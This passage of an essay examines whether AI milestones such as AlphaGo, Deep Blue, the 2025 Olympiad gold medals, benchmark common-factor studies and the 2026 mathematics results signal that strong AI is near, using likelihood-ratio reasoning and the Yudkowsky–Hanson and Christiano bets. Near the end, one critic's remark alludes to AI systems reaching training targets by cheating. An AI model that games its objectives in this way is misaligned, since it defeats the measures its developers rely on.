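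In one of her examples, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to word problems from a popular test of school mathematics. In one problem Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and the altered version adds that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Several models did much worse on the altered problems. Mitchell also describes a 2018 neural network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It had partly learned to look for a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions more often included one.

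These examples show that a high score can have a disappointing cause. They are weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because the lesion classifier was a narrow system and the kiwi experiments used models that are now several generations old. But the newest models still fit Mitchell's description. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, is far better at expert mathematics than at routine office work. She concludes that test scores have been poor predictors of success in real jobs, which require people to connect tasks and adapt to surprises.

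If she is right, a forecaster should heavily discount any single result, however impressive. But because AI abilities are jagged, a model's failures are also a poor guide to what it can do. A model that fails at something simple may be superhuman at something harder and more dangerous.

### General methods and narrow tasks

Many people who accept all this still think AlphaGo was important. They argue that observers should pay more attention to the generality of the method than to the task. If a program learned Go by a procedure with nothing about Go in it, its success might be evidence about learning in general, while the success of a program built on Go proverbs would only be evidence about Go.

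DeepMind's game-playing programs are a good test of this idea because each one used less human knowledge than the one before. The original AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from games between human experts. One of its neural networks proposed moves and another evaluated positions, and both guided a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017, used a single network and no human games. It started from random play, improved by playing against itself, and was superhuman after three days. AlphaZero applied the same procedure to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, starting from only the rules. MuZero, in 2019, learned its own model of how each game worked instead of being given the rules to plan with, and it could also learn Atari video games.

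So the method did generalise, and quickly. The *Review* of Mitchell's paper explains why with an analogy from computer science, where solving one problem can solve a whole class of problems because a programmer can translate the others into it. Once DeepMind had solved Go, other games that reward looking ahead were within reach. But the class was limited to games that had a clear score and that the program could practise as much as it needed. Housework and running a company offer neither a clear score nor that much practice.

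AlphaZero's training procedure was general, but each trained system was still narrow. DeepMind had to train a separate network for each board game, and the one that had mastered Go could not play chess. A person who learns a second board game uses some of what they learned from the first. Sceptics can therefore accept that AlphaZero was evidence about what researchers would be able to build, but deny that it was a more general intelligence than Deep Blue in any sense that matters for controlling AI.

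AlphaGo Zero revived a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI project could improve so fast that it outstripped the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson thought this unlikely because he expected powerful AI to need a lot of specialised knowledge and many components from many companies. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero did not fit this expectation at all, because one laboratory had discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go, made the program simpler, and got a stronger player. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so superhuman that its developers were losing interest.

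Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself. He also admitted that he would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress. But he argued that if AI progress has to be slow and piecemeal even after someone discovers what makes humans general, it should certainly be so before then, and that progress in Go was not slow and piecemeal.

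Hanson replied that computer science had been producing simple, general tools for decades. Sorting programs and linear regression, a standard method of statistical prediction, are both superhuman and useful in a great many fields. Yet people still solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools. AlphaGo Zero added one more tool, but it was little evidence of whether a handful of them would ever be enough for work as varied as a whole economy's. Hanson had estimated that reaching that point might take centuries at past rates of progress. He thought the best evidence would be how complicated the most broadly capable systems turned out to be.

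By that test, language models count against Hanson's position but don't refute it. One fairly simple design, trained to predict text, produced systems far broader than anything available in 2017. But Mitchell describes the finished chatbots as "highly complex software systems", which companies build with several further kinds of training and the labour of thousands of people. Several companies have also stayed close to one another, much as Hanson expected. Yudkowsky was closer to right about how simple the core of a broad system could be, but Hanson may still be right about how far ahead one laboratory can get.

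### How much a success should change a forecast

Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed about what AlphaGo Zero had done, but disagreed about how much it should surprise someone who thinks that strong AI will be slow and complicated to build. Yudkowsky thought such a person should be very surprised, and Hanson thought hardly at all. They were disagreeing about a likelihood ratio, and seeing this makes it easier to settle the dispute about whether a narrow success is a first step towards strong AI.

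The rule for revising a forecast is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that strong AI is near, say within 20 years, so the odds are 1 to 9. A program then wins at a difficult game. Suppose the probability of this win was 0.9 if strong AI is near and 0.6 if it is not, because clever engineers with fast computers often build winning programs either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%.

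Now suppose that a system learns one kind of task and then does well at many unrelated ones without further training, and that the probability of this is 0.6 if strong AI is near and 0.1 if it is not. The ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 9 and the probability that strong AI is near rises from 10% to 40%. Even if strong AI is near, this success is less likely than the first, but it is much better evidence because it would be so unusual if strong AI were not near.

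All these numbers are invented, and the answer is only as good as they are, but the calculation shows what each side has to argue. A critic who thinks a victory at Go is no evidence that strong AI is near has to hold that the ratio is exactly 1, meaning the victory was equally probable whether or not strong AI is near. Bar-Hillel's complaint about distance requires only that the ratio be close to 1. An enthusiast has to explain why the victory would have been unlikely if strong AI were still far off. "Nobody thought it was possible" is a weak explanation, because Moravec's paradox gives us reason to distrust intuitions about what is hard.

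By the same numbers, an enthusiast should also lower their estimate after disappointments. If broad transfer has a 0.6 chance of appearing when strong AI is near and a 0.1 chance when it is not, then it has a 0.4 chance of not appearing in the first case and a 0.9 chance in the second. Someone who looks for it over the agreed period and doesn't find it should lower their probability that strong AI is near from 10% to about 5%. People who raise their estimates after each success but leave them unchanged after each failure will end up confident whatever happens.

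It is also a mistake to multiply the ratios of several successes as if the successes were independent. Suppose one method wins at Go, chess and shogi, and an observer counts a ratio of 1.5 for each win. The combined ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, which raises a probability of 10% to 27%. Ten board games would raise it to 87%, which is absurd. Once a method has mastered Go from self-play, everyone should expect it to master chess, whether or not strong AI is near. Suppose the probability of the second win is then 0.98 if strong AI is near and 0.95 if it is not. The ratio for that win is only 1.03. Counting the third win the same way leaves the observer at 15%, barely above the 14% that the first win justified.

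The correct way to weigh each new success is to ask how probable it was given the earlier ones. This refines Karnofsky's argument from the many achievements of deep learning, because the variety of the tasks matters much more than their number. MuZero's step from board games to Atari was stronger evidence than another board game would have been, and the step from games to language, which took a different training method, was stronger still. The evidence is weaker if journalists and companies publicise successes and say little about failures, because hearing about a success is then likely in any case and its likelihood ratio shrinks towards 1.

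It is a fallacy to conclude from a victory at Go that there is certainly a continuous path to strong AI. Even the impressive success in the example leaves a 60% chance that strong AI is not near. But this is no reason to ignore the victory altogether, since it can still be weak evidence. Whether weak evidence should affect what anyone does depends on the decision. Raising the probability that strong AI is near from 10% to 14% would hardly change a research budget, while raising it to 40% could reasonably change a great deal.

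## What did earlier milestones turn out to foretell?

AI researchers have been reaching milestones since the 1950s, and observers have often taken them as signs that strong AI was near. For decades the best-known forecasters overestimated how quickly AI would advance, but since about 2020 many have underestimated it.

### The perceptron and the founders' forecasts

In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons that learned to sort patterns from examples. As Mitchell recounts, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine would one day walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem, and funding for neural networks almost disappeared.

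The perceptron was an ancestor of the networks behind today's language models, so the Navy's description of it as an embryo was fair. But those networks took more than fifty years to develop. Nobody could have predicted in 1958 how long that would take, because it depended on chips and datasets that did not exist yet.

The founders of AI were just as hopeful about programs built on logic. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

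Some of this confidence came from a belief among many of the young researchers that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could find those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else. If they had been right, a champion chess program would have been very strong evidence that strong AI was close.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original texts and found that some of the famous forecasts were milder in context. Simon, for example, added that people would keep an advantage in work on rough ground and in face-to-face services. In the most extreme quotation, Minsky is quoted as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. It comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article that gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and Minsky vehemently denied having said it.

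Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is harder to classify. Mitchell quotes him from 1961 as confidently expecting something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. But Muehlhauser found that Shannon told a panel that same year that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. This describes modern neural networks well. In 1963 Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

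### Were the famous failures typical?

People remember failed predictions better than cautious ones, so the well-known quotations may misrepresent what the field believed. Muehlhauser noted that the vast majority of early AI papers contained no estimate of how soon human-level machines would come, and he suspected that sceptics had less reason to write on the subject.

A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field supports him. Only 27% expected computers to show adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50, which meant after 2022. Opinion was even more pessimistic by 2006, about six years before deep learning took off. That year, the organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College polled an audience that included many prominent AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*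 that 41% thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 published predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Of these, 34 put it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A forecaster who always says "about twenty years" isn't responding to milestones, so many of these dates are little help in judging how much evidence any particular achievement provided.

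Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which became their best-known result but was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert, so some people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those by AGI researchers were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. As one would expect, people who had chosen to work on AGI were more optimistic about it.

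The database is also unrepresentative. About 70% of the individual forecasts that Muehlhauser examined came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collection is evidence that confident dates have often been wrong, but not of what most AI researchers believed.

### Expert systems

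Expert systems, the next great success, imitated specialists by applying hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules. One configured orders for Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemicals company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 more in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

The boom in expert systems then collapsed. The systems were brittle, meaning they failed in situations their rules did not cover. Mitchell thinks this was because the human specialists had relied on common sense without realizing it, and so never wrote it down. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

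This slump is weaker evidence than it looks for the sceptics who cite it and other "AI winters" when they warn against reading too much into new results. Muehlhauser concluded that the boom was mainly about useful, narrow products. The search behind the database found only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated from the growth of computing power. Senior researchers were openly worried about the hype and coined the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, several years before the slump. So although investors were badly wrong about expert systems, few experts seem to have taken the systems as a sign that strong AI was near.

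### Deep Blue and deep learning

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Commentators hailed the win as the first step of an AI revolution. Deep Blue's engineers had built special chips that let it examine about 200 million positions a second, and it judged them by criteria the engineers had tuned for chess.

Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997 refuted the AI founders' theory that a machine would need some general principle of intelligence to play chess better than any human. The win led to very little outside games. It was also weak evidence at the time that strong AI was near, because faster computers had made a win likely either way.

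Deep learning turned out very differently. In 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a decade the same approach had transformed speech recognition, translation, game playing and the prediction of protein structures. Such networks had existed since the 1970s, but in the 1980s and 1990s they had worked well on simple examples and failed on complex ones. Mitchell attributes their later success to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods.

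The enthusiasm that followed also produced false forecasts, such as the promise of millions of driverless cars by 2020. Mitchell thought in 2021 that the cycle of AI springs and winters would probably continue, but by the end of 2026 no new winter had come. One of her examples of optimism was a 2008 forecast by Shane Legg of DeepMind that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Whether Legg was right depends on what "human level" means, but his forecast now looks far better than Simon's or Minsky's.

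### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Most of these judgements rely on hindsight. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a better test, because two people who disagreed about how AI develops published their probabilities beforehand, and one also wrote how he would react to the result.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to advance fairly smoothly as developers scaled up machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected more abrupt and less predictable progress. After a long debate in late 2021, they looked for an event to which they gave different odds. They chose an AI becoming capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students, where about 8% of contestants win gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of this happening at some point from 2022 to 2025 at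 8%. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought an AI would probably not win gold, so the result would be some evidence about whose view was better but could not be decisive. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% and Christiano at 8%. An observer who began with equal confidence in the two should therefore favour Yudkowsky by two to one if an AI won gold. If none did, the ratio would be 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, which would raise confidence in him only from 50% to about 52%. Christiano added that even the larger shift might be too big, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

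He also said that gold would be "significant direct evidence" that powerful AI was coming sooner. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, a likelihood ratio of 2. It would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI far surpasses human ability in a short time, from 30% to 50%. Combined with his 8% forecast for gold, the 2040 forecasts imply that he gave gold about a 13% chance if transformative AI would arrive by 2040 and about a 6% chance if it would not. They also imply that his 25% should fall to about 24% if no AI won gold.

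Christiano called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Automated theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate, and few companies had invested in it, so he thought the result would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete. That was much closer to what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about. They had looked for questions that bore on it but failed to agree on one.

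### What happened in July 2025

Google DeepMind came close to a gold medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where two specialised systems solved four of the six problems and reached the silver standard. People had to translate the problems into formal languages first, and the systems took two to three days. Christiano had said in advance that silver would neither surprise him nor change his forecasts.

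A year later, a version of Google's general-purpose Gemini model solved five problems perfectly and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model worked from the official problem statements in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit. Its developers had given it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints. An experimental OpenAI model solved the same five problems, and OpenAI said it had used general-purpose methods rather than techniques specific to the contest. Neither model solved the sixth problem. Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won.

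Other well-informed people had also expected less. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) notes that traders on prediction markets had thought gold unlikely that year. In 2021, Alexander Wei, who went on to lead OpenAI's effort, predicted that the best AI would score 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a set of easier competition problems. He thought everyone else was too optimistic. After he joined OpenAI, a colleague asked about an IMO gold, and he still thought it "really unlikely in 2025", as he recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

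The date of the result favoured Yudkowsky, but the path to it fits Christiano's view fairly well. Wei described a steady climb through four tests, ending with the IMO, on which the best humans need roughly 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes per problem. He picked the tests afterwards and the figures are round, so this is not a careful measurement, but it looks more like fast, continuous progress than a sudden jump. When the bet was settled, one commenter said they had lost track of which views of AI had led to the disagreement.

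Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the models' gold-medal scores revealed almost nothing new about what AI could do. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the difficulty of the five problems they solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth at 50. Gemini had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, and DeepMind's specialised system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The contest happened to have no problem in the range that would have tested the models' limits. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, since each model could submit only one answer to each problem and still wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap. That matters because no program can automatically check a proof written in ordinary language, so the models had become reliable at a task that was hard to verify.

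Christiano's large update and Epoch AI's small one are compatible because they start from different dates. The gold medal was startling by the expectations of early 2022, but by June 2025 anyone following the field had seen the silver medal and that spring's results, and should already have adjusted their forecasts. Someone who did that and then made Christiano's full update in July would have counted the same progress twice.

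### One more benchmark

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) to mean much more. In October 2023, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson (@3blue1brown) — Past, present, & future of mathematics*, he asked whether an AI that could do this would be "just AGI". He reasoned that the problems require finding a new way of looking at a question, and he thought a great many valuable jobs, including his own, depended on this ability.

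Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, disagreed. He expected gold to impress him greatly, but thought it would be a historic moment like the victories at chess and Go, not one like the Industrial Revolution. He thought the obstacles to replacing workers were different, such as the difficulty of making connections over long periods and understanding another person's point of view.

Sanderson was right, and Patel said so when interviewing him again for the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026. Sanderson explained that the IMO's "dirty secret" is that people can train for many of its problems. Brute force works especially well on geometry, and in 2024 a DeepMind system solved that year's geometry problem in 19 seconds. Combinatorics problems, which are playful puzzles about counting and arranging, had stayed difficult for AI the longest, and the sixth problem in 2025 was one of them.

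But the comparison with chess was too dismissive in one respect, because the models that won gold were general-purpose. Sanderson had imagined a system trained somewhat like AlphaGo, on huge numbers of machine-checked proofs, which is closer to the specialised system that won silver. Deep Blue's successors only got better at chess, whereas a little over a year after the gold medals, a general-purpose model helped to prove a new result about prime numbers. The gold medals were a good sign of what was coming in mathematics, though a poor sign that AI was about to replace office workers.

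### Errors in both directions

Simon and Minsky were too optimistic about strong AI itself, or something close to it, while the recent forecasts that proved too cautious were mostly about particular tests, such as MATH and the IMO. Because these forecasts were about different things, they are not good evidence that forecasters used to be too optimistic and are now too pessimistic.

Recent forecasts have also erred in both directions. Levermore (2023) compared progress with AI experts' 2016 predictions and judged that text generation and coding had advanced faster than expected, while game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly. Correcting all of these forecasts for hype, or all of them for excessive caution, would have improved some and made others worse.

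Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasts of strong AI had shifted over five years from the middle of the century towards the near term, across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. The newer forecasts are not necessarily correct, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell whose probabilities deserve trust.

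### Which milestones led further

Deep Blue and the image-recognition network of 2012 were each the best in the world at one narrow task, but they differed in how much work engineers had to redo for the next task. Almost nothing in Deep Blue was useful for recognising speech. An expert system for a new subject needed new rules, which someone had to extract from a new group of specialists, whereas a neural network for a new task mostly needed new data.

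An observer can check within a few years whether a milestone's method works on other problems. Deep learning had spread to speech and Go within four years of the image-recognition contest, whereas four years after Deep Blue its method had achieved nothing comparable outside chess. Commercial success would have been a much worse guide. In 1988 expert systems were saving companies millions of dollars while neural networks handled only simple examples, so a sensible investor would have wrongly backed expert systems.

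Checking whether a method is already spreading cannot rule out one that still needs better hardware. For half a century after the perceptron, anyone who applied this check would have concluded that neural networks led nowhere. Armstrong and Sotala make a related distinction between progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, and progress by insight. People can forecast grind fairly well, but they can hardly forecast an insight nobody has had yet. Much of deep learning's spread since 2012 has been grind, with more data and more chips, and this could continue for years or run into a problem that needs a new idea. Neural networks have stalled twice before, after 1969 and again in the 1990s.

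## Do systems that improve at one task improve at others?

Neural networks spread to many tasks after 2012, but researchers still had to train a new system for each one. In a general-purpose model, improvement at one task might come with improvement at others. If a model that gets better at proving theorems also gets better at running a business, then a new theorem is a sign of progress towards strong AI; otherwise it is only a sign of progress in mathematics. Researchers have studied this question using tables of test scores, and AI's sudden success in mathematics in 2026 has given them another source of evidence.

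### From a table of scores to a common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, general intelligence, influenced performance on all the tests. Researchers now apply similar statistics to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. The example below uses four imaginary models.

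| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Office work | Common factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 15% | −1.8 |
| B | 40% | 50% | 10% | −0.8 |
| C | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0.3 |
| D | 80% | 60% | 25% | 2.3 |

One first rescales the three columns of scores so that each has an average of 0 and the same spread. Otherwise mathematics, where the scores vary most, would dominate the result. One then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.64 for mathematics and 0.54 for each of the other two. This component captures 78% of the variance (the total variation in the rescaled table), so one number for each model can replace three with little loss. A second component, which contrasts coding with office work, captures another 20%. Factor analysis is a closely related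 method that treats scores as the result of hidden abilities plus chance.

Rescaling discards the absolute level of the scores. Model D is the best of the four at everything, yet it fails three-quarters of the office tasks. Halving every office score wouldn't change the weights, the common factor or the 78%. A strong common factor therefore means that a model that beats others at one task will usually beat them at other tasks too. It may still do badly at some of those tasks, so a strong common factor is compatible with extreme jaggedness.

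### What the studies found

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and others analysed the scores of 29 language models on HELM, a wide-ranging set of tests. They found three factors, which they labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (the skill of predicting text). These labels are loose; according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the "comprehension" factor also covered factual knowledge, common sense and some deductive reasoning. A later analysis of a public leaderboard found only two factors. One combined reading and writing with subject knowledge, and the other was strongly related to scores on every test. The number of factors evidently depends on which models and tests are included.

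In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) wanted to predict how larger models would perform without paying to train a series of them. Such predictions usually use three to five models from one family and hold only for that family. The researchers compressed the scores of 77 existing models on eight benchmarks into three components, and gave each family its own rate of converting computing power into ability. This compression is useful only if the benchmarks measure some of the same skills.

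Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, used a larger collection of tests. It started from the 39 benchmarks behind Epoch AI's capability index and kept those created since 2023, along with models that had at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance, close to the 40–60% that psychologists typically find for general intelligence in people. All its weights were positive, and among the twelve most important tests they ranged from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI estimated each of the many missing scores from five similar cases, which may make the data look more consistent than they are.

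Epoch AI has also compared the order in which 17 benchmarks rank the models. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the median agreement between two benchmarks was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If skills such as coding and mathematics were unrelated, that gap should have been far larger.

### Why scores might rise together

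A table of scores that mixes old and new models will show a strong common factor almost regardless of what connects the skills. Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A benchmark that covers a long period will therefore correlate with the others even if current models differ on it.

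Newer models have usually also been trained with more computing power and data, so the common factor partly measures scale. But in the leaderboard analysis, a model's size, measured by its number of adjustable values, accounted for only 25% of the variation in the general factor.

The results also depend on which tests are included. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can set and mark, so the tables contain many coding and science questions and no nursing. People also don't fit the pattern, because they find some tests trivial that the best models fail. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay, describes an index like Epoch AI's as measuring a propensity to score highly across benchmarks, which can be a distorted reflection of ability. The essay compares such an index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase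 in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

Scores on different tasks could rise together for two reasons, and even a perfect table of scores would not distinguish them. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets better results on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but the scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on all those skills at once.

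Epoch AI's second component gave a hint that improvement at one task may not carry over to others, though the component was only borderline significant. It gave high weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out a long series of actions, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers were also spending heavily on training material for particular industries, which would make little sense if general improvement were enough. Epoch AI thought this spending was stronger evidence than Claudiness, but still not decisive.

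About a year later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This shows that the weakness in mathematics was temporary, but it doesn't show whether systems that improve at one task improve at others. Claude may have improved at mathematics because it improved at reasoning in general, or because Anthropic decided to train it on mathematics. Outsiders would need to know how much of the training was mathematical to tell which.

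This evidence doesn't cover single-purpose systems. Epoch AI's requirement of eight benchmark scores excludes a chess engine, which couldn't attempt the other tests. If one were included, it would have a superhuman score in chess and zeros on everything else. The common factor was found across general-purpose models, most of them built by companies in similar ways, so it isn't evidence that a better Stockfish brings strong AI closer.

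### The mathematics of 2026

If improvement spreads, a dramatic advance in one field should soon be followed by advances in others. The most dramatic advance so far came in mathematics in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers needed only a week to adapt the core technique and disprove another major conjecture.

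By July, mathematicians had a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture was, roughly, that if a transformation built from polynomials changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, other polynomials can reverse it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In September, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

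On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of the most expensive version of ChatGPT. The model's skill within mathematics was very broad. The problems came from most broad areas of the subject, whereas human mathematicians usually specialise in one or two.

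The model's results were also far from uniform. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on who picks the problems. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out. A list of the failures would be more useful than another hundred successes for finding out what kind of problem is still too hard.

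On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Others soon compressed it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000.

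Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. A panel of forecasters with outstanding records had estimated a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most solved in any single year was four.

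Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results in djbinder's count of the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the share among OpenAI's 372 at 21%. These figures don't support the common argument that AI's results are less impressive because it is good at finding counterexamples, which take persistence more than understanding.

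It is harder to say how far the skill extends beyond mathematics. AI has also produced a series of major results in theoretical computer science, which is just as deductive. Results in physics are mixed. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens, or fragments of text, trying and failing to develop a realistic quantum theory of gravity. The article suggests that AI does worse the more a field depends on experiment. One failure at a problem that physicists have been unable to solve for generations is poor evidence of that, but the suggestion makes sense, because a laboratory experiment takes time however clever its designer is.

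Eliezer Yudkowsky said that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the mathematical result that would be a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. *Understanding AI* allows that a proof could be such a sign, but also that the intelligence needed for it may not extend very far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. In that case, AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

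### Patel's argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel once thought that an Olympiad gold medal might amount to AGI. In November 2026, he argued more carefully in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that skill in mathematics will spread to AI research, and that AI research will then produce the other abilities. He no longer assumes that mathematical skill will itself spread to everything else.

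He starts by observing that current AI is exceptionally good at well-scoped problems, which have a clear statement and a clear test of success. He concedes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics, but points out that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. He also thinks AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a new concept such as group theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can find out by running it.

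Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Its central mechanism, called attention, was already known. Patel says his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing pieces. Patel thinks this kind of discovery takes persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring ideas, and that AI has been making such discoveries in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

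In a later discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it can solve Millennium problems but can't edit his videos. He also said AI was still worse than humans at almost everything. But GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at basically everything, and he expects automated research to produce a gain of that size in a single year. His argument only requires that skill in mathematics transfer to AI research, so it is much harder to refute by pointing to things that AI does badly.

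Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that the hard part of AI research is defining a good measure. She argued that most of the work is turning vague goals into targets that a system can't reach by cheating. Patel answered that some good measures already exist. While a model is learning to predict text, researchers can test it on text it has never seen, and a lower prediction error is a direct sign of progress. He added that advances in learning methods tend to improve results on many measures at once. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

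This answers only part of Wu's objection. Companies do a great deal of further training to turn a good text predictor into a good lawyer or a trustworthy assistant. Patel's point about the transformer is also about a method, which people applied to new tasks with new data. Someone in the contingent world can agree that methods spread and still expect each new skill to need its own data.

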